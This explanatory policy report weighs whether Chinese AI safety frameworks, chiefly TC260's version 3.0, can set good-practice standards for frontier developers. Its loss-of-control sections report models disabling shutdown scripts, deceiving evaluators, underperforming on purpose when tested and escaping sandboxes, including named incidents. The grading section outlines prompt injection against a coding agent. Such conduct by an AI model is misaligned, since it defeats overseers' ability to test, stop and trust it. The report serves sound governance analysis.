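# Chinese frameworks and commitments as sources of frontier AI safety practice

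## What counts as a source of good practice, and which Chinese documents are candidates

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Companies that build such models adopt safeguards against misuse, for instance in cyberattacks or weapons development, and against loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. When a developer claims that its safeguards are adequate, an assessor needs a standard to judge that claim against. Three Chinese documents are plausible candidates: the AI Safety Governance Framework of a national standards committee, now in its third version; the AI Safety Commitments that 17 companies made in December 2024; and the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which a Shanghai laboratory and a research group produced together.

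The assessor must decide whether any of these can serve as a benchmark, meaning a standard for judging a developer's safeguards. (Researchers often use "benchmark" for a set of test questions for models, but "test suite" is clearer.) A standards drafter faces much the same decision, as does a developer who wants to defend its safeguards by citing a text it has followed. All three need an account of what gives a text authority, and British safety law has a well-developed one.

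### Good practice and state of the art

Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, British duty-holders must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means weighing a risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it further. They rarely make this calculation from scratch. In the nuclear industry, they mostly apply established good practice and produce evidence that they have done so, according to *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the term "good practice" only for standards it has judged and recognised as satisfying the law in a relevant case (*Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*, 2003).

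Applied to AI, good practice is the set of measures that a competent body recognises as the standard a careful developer should meet for a given risk. State of the art means the most effective measures now available, whether or not most developers use them. A safeguard that one laboratory invented last month may be state of the art, but nobody would fault its competitors for lacking it. Citing a Chinese text can therefore mean claiming either that a careful developer *should* meet it or that it describes an effective measure. The first claim needs the backing of a competent body, while the second needs technical evidence, and the issuer's rank does little to support it.

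On the British account, a text is authoritative because a competent body recognises it. HSE gives the most weight to Approved Codes of Practice. If a defendant ignored the relevant part of a code, a court will find them at fault unless they can show that they complied with the law in some other way. HSE gives less weight to other written sources it may recognise, such as guidance from other government departments, standards from standards-making organisations, and guidance agreed by a body that represents an industry. The standards committee's framework resembles the government guidance and the standards, and the companies' commitments resemble the industry guidance. The Shanghai framework has no obvious place on the list, though HSE leaves the list open. HSE also requires that good practice has a clearly defined scope and can be specified clearly, either in writing or as a well-defined industry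 practice.

Recognition has limits where the stakes are high. For hazards that could harm large numbers of people in a single event, HSE warns that good practice may not be enough if the circumstances fall partly outside its scope. The duty-holder must comply with it, then ask what else would reduce the risk, and adopt whatever is reasonably practicable. For some hazards, according to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, good practice may not exist at all. Frontier AI seems closer to these cases than to the guarding of a lathe, so even a Chinese text that fully qualified would set a floor. (In HSE (2025) the regulator announced a review of its guidelines for inspectors, but no intent to change the principles of its framework for tolerable risk.)

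### The bodies behind the texts

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. It guides National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes technical standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places TC260 under CAC and names TC260 and CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, as joint publishers of version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The official notice of version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names TC260 as the issuer and lists a CAC data and technology centre among the drafters, so CAC's role went beyond approving the text.

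The December 2024 commitments came from a different part of the state. The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. AIIA announced the commitments, and the signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, also signed. It had already joined the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, so it is a useful example of a company that has made both Chinese and international commitments.

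Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that tests frontier models, wrote the third candidate with Concordia AI. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes Concordia as an AI safety and governance research group with bases in Beijing and Singapore. Concordia is also one of the main groups writing about Chinese AI policy in English, so its commentary on the Shanghai framework is not an independent check.

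These groups overlap. Alibaba and Huawei signed the AIIA commitments, and both appear in the acknowledgements of version 2.0 of the TC260 framework. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called that version a "major leap" in a commentary on CAC's website, according to China Daily.

| Text | Issuer | Version and date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework ("TC260 framework") | TC260 | 1.0, 9 September 2024 | None; superseded |
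| | TC260 with CNCERT-CC | 2.0, 15 September 2025 | None; superseded |
| | TC260 | 3.0, 14 September 2026 | Current; non-binding guidance |
| AI Safety Commitments | AIIA and 17 companies | December 2024 | Voluntary promise |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework ("Shanghai framework") | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | 1.0, July 2025 | None; superseded |
| | The same | 2.0, July 2026 | Current; no legal force |

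Two technical reports, both titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025; Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), are easy to confuse with the Shanghai framework because its name is almost the same. The reports assess the risks of particular models. The second is labelled "Version 1.5" and dated 15 February 2026. That number belongs to the series of reports, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a stage between versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework.

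### The Chinese order of authority

Chinese documents on AI range from statutes to promises, and their English titles seldom show which kind they are. The table gives one example at each level, from strongest to weakest.

| Level | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Binding | Cybersecurity Law |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Binding | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
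| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Voluntary, unless a rule or contract makes it a condition | GB/T 45654-2025, basic requirements for generative AI services |
| Guidance document (GB/Z) | Advisory, within the national standards series | GB/Z 185-2026, on the identity of AI agents |
| TC260 practice guide | Advice from the committee's secretariat on applying laws and standards | TC260-PG-202515A, on emergency response for generative AI services |
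| Framework | Non-binding; raw material for standards | TC260 framework 3.0 |
| Voluntary commitment | The signatories' own word | AI Safety Commitments |

Regulators also issue administrative measures, which are binding and rank between the laws and the standards. The best-known example is the July 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services.

TC260's own drafting reflects these ranks. In January 2026 its secretariat put out for comment a practice guide on the safe use of AI applications, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026). The guide tells organisations to "satisfy" (满足) the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 for labels on AI-generated content, and to "refer to" (参考) the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 for training data. The TC260 framework ranks lower still. It is not among the guide's normative references, the documents whose content forms an indispensable part of the guide, and appears only in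 an explanatory note and as the source of a few definitions.

However, a document with low formal rank can still have practical force. In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document on assessing generative AI services. It had no legal force of its own and was not yet even a recommended standard, but it became, in effect, part of the requirements for registering a public chatbot. Concordia AI recounts that a developer had to test its model against a question bank covering the risks in the document, and that both provincial and national regulators had to approve the registration. An assessor should therefore check both a Chinese text's rank and whether any binding procedure relies on it.

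Less binding documents can also lead to more binding ones. Within about four months of publishing version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of the labelling standards in that plan have since taken effect. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect the Chinese system to turn guidance into binding rules much faster. They also think the text is mainly meant for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, despite its official English translation. If they are right, the framework is a stronger sign of coming rules than a diplomatic document would be. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with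 some independence. TC260 devotes an appendix of version 3.0 to the same subject. Some of that appendix may become mandatory, but until a standard takes effect, a developer can depart from the appendix without breaking any rule.

An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) names "the Chinese government" as the issuer of version 3.0, which could lead a foreign reader to mistake a committee's guidance for a regulation.

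### Citing a superseded version

TC260 has replaced its framework every September since 2024, so citations soon go out of date. A July 2026 survey from Fudan University, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), presents version 2.0 as China's framework, which was correct at the time but outdated two months later. AGORA's database entry, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, is more misleading because it lists the first version as "enacted", which suggests that it is legally binding and still current.

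Readers can usually spot a citation of an outdated version by what it leaves out. TC260 introduced its principles for grading risks in version 2.0, as SESEC, the European standardisation expert seconded to China, noted at the time, so an argument based on version 1.0 will not include them. Version 3.0 added an appendix on agents and, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a discussion of real incidents in which models deceived evaluators or refused shutdown commands. An argument based on version 2.0 will lack both.

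Under a rule of Chinese drafting practice, which TC260 states in its January 2026 practice guide, a dated normative reference means that edition only, while an undated one means the latest edition with all its amendments. In a note in the same guide, TC260 tells organisations to use framework "2.0" to help identify risks. By analogy with a dated reference, the note refers only to version 2.0, even though TC260 has since replaced it, and will do so until someone revises the guide. Another note misnumbers the data annotation standard as GB/T 45652-2025, while the guide's own reference list has GB/T 45674-2025. Checking number, title and year against each other can catch such errors, which occur even in the issuer's own documents.

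The only proper use of older versions is to establish what a developer could have known at an earlier date. The newest version is the right starting point for judging safeguards now in place. HSE similarly says that when a code for industrial plant moves to a higher standard, the duty-holder should examine whether the existing plant can reasonably meet it.

### Translating 安全

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) covers both "safety", usually protection from accidents and unintended harm, and "security", usually protection from attackers, and only context shows which is meant. The cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates the word both ways, as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Official usage for AI has been moving towards "safety". Concordia AI observed that when the Communist Party's Third Plenum called for AI oversight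 systems in July 2024, the official English version used "safety", whereas translations of some earlier documents had used "security".

One error is to write "security" where the subject is safety, as CADE's headline *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* does. A reader who sees only that title may assume the framework is about network defence and miss that TC260 also addresses loss of control in it. Chinese specialists distinguish the two fields. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) contrasts AI 安全 with traditional network security and data security, saying that AI risks take more varied forms and are harder to test for.

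The reverse error does more damage to an assessment. The January 2026 practice guide cites GB/T 45654-2025 for testing whether a service prevents illegal, misleading or inaccurate output. The standard has 安全 in its title, and an English speaker who reads "safety requirements for generative AI" might expect tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer could pass the output tests and still have no evidence about whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

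The official English translation does not always make clear whether a clause is about safety, either. Under the heading "Inherent safety risks of AI", TC260 includes back doors in chips and the danger that foreign export controls will cut off supplies. Most English speakers would call the first a security risk and the second a trade policy issue. The solution is to classify each clause by the harm it describes rather than the noun it uses, and to quote the Chinese word wherever the argument depends on it.

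### Specificity, independence and evidence of use

After confirming the version, rank and translation of a text, an assessor can use three tests to judge how much to rely on it. Specificity is how precisely a clause states who must do what, when, to what level and with what proof. Independence is how free a source is from the influence of those it judges and of authorities with a stake in the matter. When two sources agree, independence also covers whether each reached its view without copying the other. Evidence of use is the public record of developers applying the text to real models and changing what they do as a result.

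## What the TC260 AI Safety Governance Framework asks developers to do

Version 3.0 follows what TC260 calls the framework's core logic: classify the risks, respond with technology, then govern comprehensively (风险分类、技术应对、综合治理). Xinhua reported at the release that TC260 had kept this sequence from the earlier versions. A developer has to read several sections to find everything TC260 asks them to do about a particular risk.

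### From a risk entry to a duty

Section 2 lists the risks, and section 3 gives technical measures in the same order, for inherent risks (3.1), application risks (3.2) and derivative risks (3.3). Section 4 is about governance, and much of it concerns the authorities more than companies. Its headings cover overall policy design, governance capacity, regulatory sandboxes, safety management and consensus building. Section 5 gives guidelines for four activities: developing models and algorithms, building and deploying applications, operating and managing them, and using them. An appendix on grading helps readers match the strength of the measures to the danger.

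A company that trains a model and sells it as a coding agent able to run commands on customers' computers would find an entry under agent risks on the misuse of identities and permissions, which covers hijacked credentials and excessive authorisation. The company would go to section 3.2 for technical measures, grade the system, and check section 4 for what the authorities expect of its management. Three of the four sets of guidelines in section 5 would apply to it, because it developed the model, built the application and runs the service. A hospital that only bought the agent would mainly need the guidelines on operation and use.

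The framework has had this breadth since version 1.0 came out in 2024, when China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted that TC260 had given everyone from developers to ordinary internet users a role. In version 3.0, the guidelines for people who use AI take up about four pages of the Chinese text, compared with about two for those who develop models. Much of the document concerns people other than the developers whose safeguards an assessor of frontier AI would examine.

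The general instruction to companies is to build safety requirements into every stage of a product, from design through development, launch and operation to withdrawal, according to CCTV's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Government departments concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and assessment. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, told CCTV that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and the regulator should carry out spot checks. Li also said that the content and scope of the tests should change as the technology does, with assessments at each stage and emergency tests throughout.

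Much of that testing does not exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC data and technology centre that helped draft the framework, said in the same CCTV report that compliance testing needed improvement. He said there was a lack of routine professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. Developers therefore have no common test to prove that they have followed TC260 on guardrails.

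### Inherent, application and derivative risks

TC260 defines inherent risks as technical flaws or weaknesses in the models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure that make up an AI system. It lists 17 of them, including hallucination (false or invented model output), poisoned training data and stolen model weights. Some are familiar machine learning problems, such as discrimination and decisions that nobody can explain. One entry covers synthetic data, which can make a model worse if developers add it to the training set without screening it.

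The entry on unreliable safety mechanisms will interest frontier developers more, because TC260 criticises both closed and open models. The maker of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, so the rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. With an open model, anyone can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the maker cannot send a fix to every copy.

Application risks arise when people misuse, abuse or maliciously exploit AI. TC260 begins with agents, noting that an attacker may hijack their tools or corrupt their stored memories. It then covers embodied AI (具身智能), meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. Its examples include a sudden change of light that distorts what a machine perceives, a control fault that injures a person, one failing unit in a group that sets off a chain of accidents, and emotional dependence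 on a humanlike care robot.

Derivative risks are the effects of AI on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. On the English contents page, TC260 translates 衍生 as "secondary" in the heading for the risks and as "derivative" in the heading for the measures against them, so a search for only one of the words will find only one of the two headings. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" the day after the release, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

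The framework lists loss-of-control risks under more than one family. A model that deceives its testers is an inherent risk, an agent that starts a cyberattack on its own is an application risk, and an AI that escapes human control entirely is a derivative risk. A developer who looks only at derivative risks would miss the behaviour its engineers are most likely to meet first. The derivative risks also take up only about two pages of the Chinese text, and the measures against them about one. The appendix on agents is about nine pages long, which leaves far more room for practical controls.

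### Biological and chemical weapons

TC260 has listed access to nuclear and biochemical weapon knowledge as a danger since version 1.0 of the framework, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In version 2.0, it warned in more detail of a loss of control over knowledge and capabilities relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It feared that extremists and terrorists might acquire such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents while answering.

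One measure that TC260 paired with this risk in version 2.0 was to "ensure exclusion of sensitive data" on such weapons from training (translation quoted by Sheehan and Singer). The measure is sensible but fits the risk poorly. Filtering the training data reduces what the model learns about weapons, but a model that can search the web or a document store may still find what was removed. To address retrieval, the developer would also have to control which sources the model can reach and what it does with the results.

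A second difficulty is that complete exclusion may be impossible. Sheehan and Singer read the risk entry as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. If training does inevitably take in such knowledge, an assessor would want to know how much dangerous ability remains after filtering, and evidence that the developer filtered its data would not show that.

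According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks that feature in the American debate. This suggests that weapons remain within its scope, but the wording of the quoted measure comes from version 2.0. A developer who cites the current framework should take the measure from section 3 of version 3.0 and quote the Chinese text alongside it.

Readers can also easily cite the wrong biological risk, because version 2.0 has a separate clause on research ethics in sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, where AI makes biological information more widely accessible. Wang Lihong, a CAC official, raised the same concern on 1 September 2026, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. That clause might lead a laboratory to set up an ethics review, but it gives no standard for judging whether a public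 chatbot would help someone make a pathogen.

### Automated cyberattack

Version 3.0 of the TC260 framework gives AI's effect on cybersecurity its own heading, and the first three entries under it describe different problems. The first is that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, because a person can instruct a system in ordinary language to carry out a complex attack, or can build autonomous attack tools and spread them. The second is that defenders fall behind because their systems rely on fixed rules and known samples. The third is that an agent with a legitimate task oversteps its rules, forms an intention to attack and breaks into a system without anyone having asked it to.

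Different people have to address these problems. A developer can try to make its model refuse malicious requests, but it cannot replace the outdated defences of a bank or a power company. The third case involves no malicious request, so the safeguard has to limit what the agent can do.

Technical measures for this family belong in section 3.2, but TC260 indicates the relevant controls in the risk entry's box on autonomous attacks. TC260 explains that agents now have permission to use networks, run programs and handle files. Faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations if constraints on the model's behaviour, sandbox isolation and real-time monitoring are inadequate. A developer should therefore be able to show that it restricts the agent's behaviour, isolates the agent from outside systems and monitors it while it runs.

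The agent appendix adds access controls. According to OhmyNews, TC260 wants each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, with human approval for high-risk operations. These controls help with an agent that oversteps its task, but they do much less against a criminal who has full control of a model and wants it to attack. In that case the developer depends on the model's guardrails, and Wang Zhiwei said routine tests for those were missing.

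"Sandbox" has two meanings in the framework. In the box on cyberattacks, it means an isolated computing environment that keeps a model away from real systems. In the section on governance, it means a regulatory sandbox, in which authorities let a company test a new product under supervision, with some tolerance for error. A company could take part in a regulatory sandbox and still run its agent with poor technical isolation.

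### Loss of control

TC260 first described the risk of losing control of AI by speculating about the future, and has since moved towards reporting present behaviour. In version 1.0 it said only that one could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, competing with humans for control. A year later it added that such a change might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Engineers could test little in either scenario.

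Version 3.0 of the TC260 framework includes an entry on behaviour that departs from expectations. To complete a task, a model may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safety protections, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A developer can design a test for each of these behaviours. An accompanying box describes models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test, and models that broke out of isolation and entered real external systems to improve their test scores.

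TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no companies. The last one resembles the July 2026 incident in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face, which The Standard also mentions. The newspaper also reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute in August.

In version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 proposed "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations (quoted in Sheehan and Singer). Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a limit, while one-click control lets a person stop it immediately. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 also called for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. Version 3.0 also has an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI.

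The incidents TC260 reports show why a stop button may not be enough. A model that can edit its own shutdown script could disable the button, so the control must run where the model cannot change it. A developer that relies on this measure should show where the control runs, who can operate it and whether the model has permission to change it. A successful test with a cooperative model is weak evidence that the control would stop a model that resists.

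Deception also weakens the checks that Li Yangchun described. Self-assessment, third-party verification and regulator spot checks could all give false reassurance if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves accordingly. TC260 concedes that such behaviour makes safety evaluation less effective. Its general aims also include research into consensus guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, so it does not regard the matter as settled.

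### What each revision changed

TC260 kept the basic structure in version 2.0 and added detail to each section, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 1.0 focused on inherent and application risks, while version 2.0 paid more attention to derivative risks such as effects on employment and ethics. Version 1.0 mentioned employment only in a brief, ambiguous passage.

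Besides risk grading, the main additions in version 2.0 concerned loss of control and open models. TC260 added "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" to its governance principles. The Standard reports that an expert commentary on CAC's website linked the new principle to threats to human survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

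Sheehan and Singer regard version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 warned that a defect in a base model could spread to the many products built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". It proposed strengthening the assessment of how such defects spread. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, with good reason, because an assessment that finds a defect cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

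In version 3.0, TC260 shifted its attention from models' answers to their actions. According to Wen, large models moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks as agents in late 2025. He says TC260 gave agents and embodied AI their own headings because an agent's actions in a virtual space can now affect the physical world. Within the principle on loss of control, TC260 now singles out runaway agents as a prominent risk.

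In the preface, TC260 says there are signs that models are recursively improving themselves, with each gain helping to produce the next. It says people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. This concern is more immediate than the sudden leap discussed in version 2.0, because TC260 describes a process that has already begun. However, the preface calls for vigilance without giving developers an instruction on self-improvement.

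Version 3.0 has a separate section on regulatory sandboxes. OhmyNews reports that TC260 provides for entry conditions in each sector and for circumstances in which a participant is exempt from liability. Sandboxes fit TC260's stated priorities, the first of which is promoting innovation. They also make a developer's practices harder to assess, because a product in a sandbox may be running under relaxed rules, and its safeguards may not show what the developer would do on the open market.

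### Subjects that Western frontier texts mostly leave out

Western texts on frontier safety tend to concentrate on catastrophic harm. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is typical. It takes the perspective of a hypothetical developer dealing with potential catastrophic risks, and draws mainly on the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Job losses and trade restrictions are outside its scope, but TC260's framework covers both, along with several political and cultural subjects.

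The evidence that these subjects are in the current version is uneven, as the table shows.

| Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Supply cut-offs caused by export controls | Official text of 3.0, entry 2.1.4(c) |
| Illegal content | Official text of 3.0, entries 2.1.1(c) and 2.1.3(a) |
| Effects on social structure, the environment and culture | Official text of 3.0, definition of derivative risks |
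| Falling demand for traditional labour | Version 2.0, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer; CAC official's remarks in September 2026 |
| Ideological security, cognitive warfare and information cocoons | Commentary on 3.0 by OhmyNews |
| Respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides | Account of appendix 3 by OhmyNews |

In its entry on export controls, TC260 accuses "certain countries" (个别国家) of using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to block the global AI supply chain, creating a risk that chips, software, tools and services become unavailable. A company might respond by finding other suppliers, which would make its business more secure but would not help an assessor judge whether its model is dangerous.

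Two weeks before the release, CAC official Wang Lihong made the same complaint as part of a broader criticism of "technological hegemony". Wang also accused some countries of publishing misleading test reports to discredit others' models, according to Global Times. Wang made that accusation at a press conference, and it is not part of the framework.

Content control also appears in the technical entries. TC260 names the output of illegal information as the harm from attacks that trick a model into ignoring its guardrails. A Western developer would more often worry that the same attack could get the model to help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

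Employment is a simpler case. TC260 warned of a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor" in version 2.0, Wang Lihong repeated the point in September 2026, and the definition of derivative risks in version 3.0 is easily broad enough to include it. The remaining items, such as ideological security and information cocoons (in which personalised feeds and a user's own choices shut out other views), depend on OhmyNews's reading. An assessor should find the relevant clause in the Chinese text before making any claim about them.

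### Who drafted it, and what force it has

Besides CAC's data and technology centre, the drafters of version 3.0 included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, according to Xinhua. OhmyNews counts 26 participating institutes, universities and companies. The drafters include both the regulator's staff and firms from the industry that the framework covers. They bring technical knowledge, but some of them have a stake in the outcome.

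Guo Jiakun told foreign journalists that version 3.0 sets out recommendations. Wen also calls it non-binding guidance, but says regulators can use it as a yardstick (标尺) when they supervise companies. If he is right, a Chinese developer that ignores the framework may have to explain why. He also expects companies that follow it voluntarily to earn more trust from their users.

### A forerunner of binding standards, or a map of concerns

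The strongest reason to expect binding rules is what TC260 did after publishing the earlier versions, which suggests that it means to turn its guidance into standards. After version 1.0, it drafted a plan that led to labelling standards. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard on classifying and grading risks, as Sheehan and Singer report. It has also set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on the safety of agents, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

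Agents are the clearest example. In May 2026 CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says the mandatory agent safety standard now in preparation would be the world's first. *The Standard*, which reports both the policy and Tse's claim, also reports that Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while CAC finished its rules on generative AI, so the authorities can make companies wait when they want rules to come before deployment.

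The May policy can also support the opposite reading, that TC260 may have collected decisions on agents that others had already made. The ministries issued the policy four months before version 3.0, and China had already published its guidance on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026. If this reading is right, the framework would be a good record of official concerns but would be of little use for predicting new rules.

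TC260 also has not produced binding rules evenly across its subjects. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and asked how the Communist Party ranks them. Control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and Sheehan and Singer do not expect that to change. The standards that took effect after version 1.0 cover the labelling of AI-generated content, not tests for weapons knowledge or deceptive models.

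Commentators also differ on how practical the document has become. Geopolitechs thought version 1.0 worked more like a "declaration" of goals and principles. Sheehan and Singer found even the grading system in version 2.0 "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and noted that the framework's drafters call on each sector's regulators to adapt it. OhmyNews calls version 3.0 a manual ready for use in the field. That seems overstated, since one of its drafters says the tests for guardrails are still missing.

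How well the framework predicts binding rules therefore depends on the subject. For agents, a policy is in place and a mandatory standard is in preparation, so a developer that sells agents in China would be wise to prepare for controls like those in the appendix. A formal standard for risk grading has been in development since September 2025. Neither Sheehan and Singer nor The Standard describes a comparable follow-on project on biological and chemical weapons. A developer that cites TC260 on these weapons can point to an official concern and a recommended measure, but there is no sign yet of a binding standard.

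## How to grade a system's risk and manage an AI agent under the TC260 framework

Two appendices of version 3.0 come closest to a working procedure. Appendix 1, about three pages in the Chinese text, sets out principles for grading how serious a risk is. Appendix 2 covers managing an AI agent from its design until the operator switches it off.

### The factors and the five grades

Under principle 1.2 of the TC260 framework, a company grades its risks by application scenario (应用场景), level of intelligence (智能化水平) and scale of application (应用规模), then chooses measures to match. The list ends with the character 等, which can mean "and so on" or simply close a list, so a company could argue that other factors count too.

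SESEC listed the five risk grades in version 2.0 as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 also has five grades.

TC260 gives no weights or thresholds for the factors in principle 1.2 and expects others to supply much of the detail. According to OhmyNews, the framework informs national standards, which inform sector rules, which in turn inform each company's own grading. SESEC reports that in 2025 TC260 began preparing a national standard with the working title *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. Until that standard or a sector rule specifies the grading method, two companies could grade the same system differently and both claim to have followed TC260.

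In version 1.0, TC260 only introduced the idea of grading AI systems. A year later, version 2.0 made the larger change of grading risks instead. The difference matters because one system can carry a low risk of leaking personal data and a major risk of damaging a customer's servers.

The change from version 2.0 to 3.0 looks smaller. Both versions name the same three factors and use five grades, although OhmyNews presents the five grades as new. CCTV reports that version 3.0 puts more emphasis on grading and on matching measures to the level of risk. A developer that graded its product under version 2.0 has no obvious reason to expect a different result, but should check the wording of the new appendix before reusing the old grade.

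### Grading a coding agent

Suppose a company sells a coding agent to an online retailer. The agent reads bug reports, writes fixes and runs commands on the production servers that take customers' orders.

The application scenario is the easiest factor to describe. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理*, a two-part guide to agent compliance written by lawyers, describes what can go wrong when an agent has this kind of access. An attacker can hide a command in text the agent reads, which may cause it to delete a directory or upload sensitive files. The agent may also install a poisoned software package that gives an outsider remote control of the production system. For the retailer, that would mean lost orders and leaked customer data. For a hospital, the same fault could delay treatment, so the seller cannot give its agent one grade for all customers.

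"Level of intelligence" is harder to apply because it could mean the underlying model's ability or the agent's autonomy, which is how much it does without a person. Requiring an engineer to approve every deployment lowers the grade only if the company reads the term as autonomy.

Scale is also ambiguous. The company could count its customers, the servers the agent can reach or the people who depend on those servers. A single customer, such as a retailer, might have 40 servers and five million shoppers.

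A cautious assessor might grade the risk "major" because the agent acts on live systems and a failure would affect millions of people. Another might count only one customer, give credit for the approval step and grade it "considerable". Principle 1.2 allows either grade, so an assessor who receives a grade from a developer should ask how the developer interpreted each factor.

In the second part of the Mondaq guide, the lawyers suggest a more definite scheme for companies' internal use. It divides agents into four levels and puts changes to production systems in the highest, alongside automatic payments and medical advice. The lawyers also consider whether an action's results can be reversed, which is not one of TC260's three named factors. Reversibility matters a great deal for the coding agent, because an engineer can usually undo a bad code change but cannot restore a deleted database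 that has no backup.

Other Chinese documents also use numbered levels, but these levels do not all measure risk. Xinhuanet's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026) announced a guide to assistant agents that the website, which belongs to the state news agency, produced with CAICT and others. The guide grades an agent's protections from L1 to L5, with L5 the strongest, whereas the fifth grade in the TC260 framework means the highest risk. A seller that advertises "level 5" under the guide is claiming that its agent can resist advanced, persistent attackers.

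| Scale | What it grades | Meaning of the top level | Where the coding agent falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework, five grades | Risk | Extremely serious risk | Considerable or major, depending on judgement |
| Xinhuanet and CAICT guide, L1–L5 | Protections | Strongest protection | Depends on its safeguards |
| Mondaq lawyers' scheme, L1–L4 | What the agent can do | Major legal, financial, safety or consumer effects | L4 |

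A grade also needs revisiting if, for example, the company later lets its agent deploy code without approval or sells it to a thousand more retailers. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who called the framework a yardstick for regulators, told CCTV, in remarks China Daily published in English, that the level of specific risks found during innovation should determine the level of safety measures.

### The agent's life under appendix 2

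OhmyNews compares appendix 2 to personnel management, in which an employer hires someone, delegates powers to them, approves sensitive decisions and closes the accounts when they leave. *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, lists the stages that version 3.0 covers: design, deployment, instruction input, planning, tool use, memory, output and deactivation.

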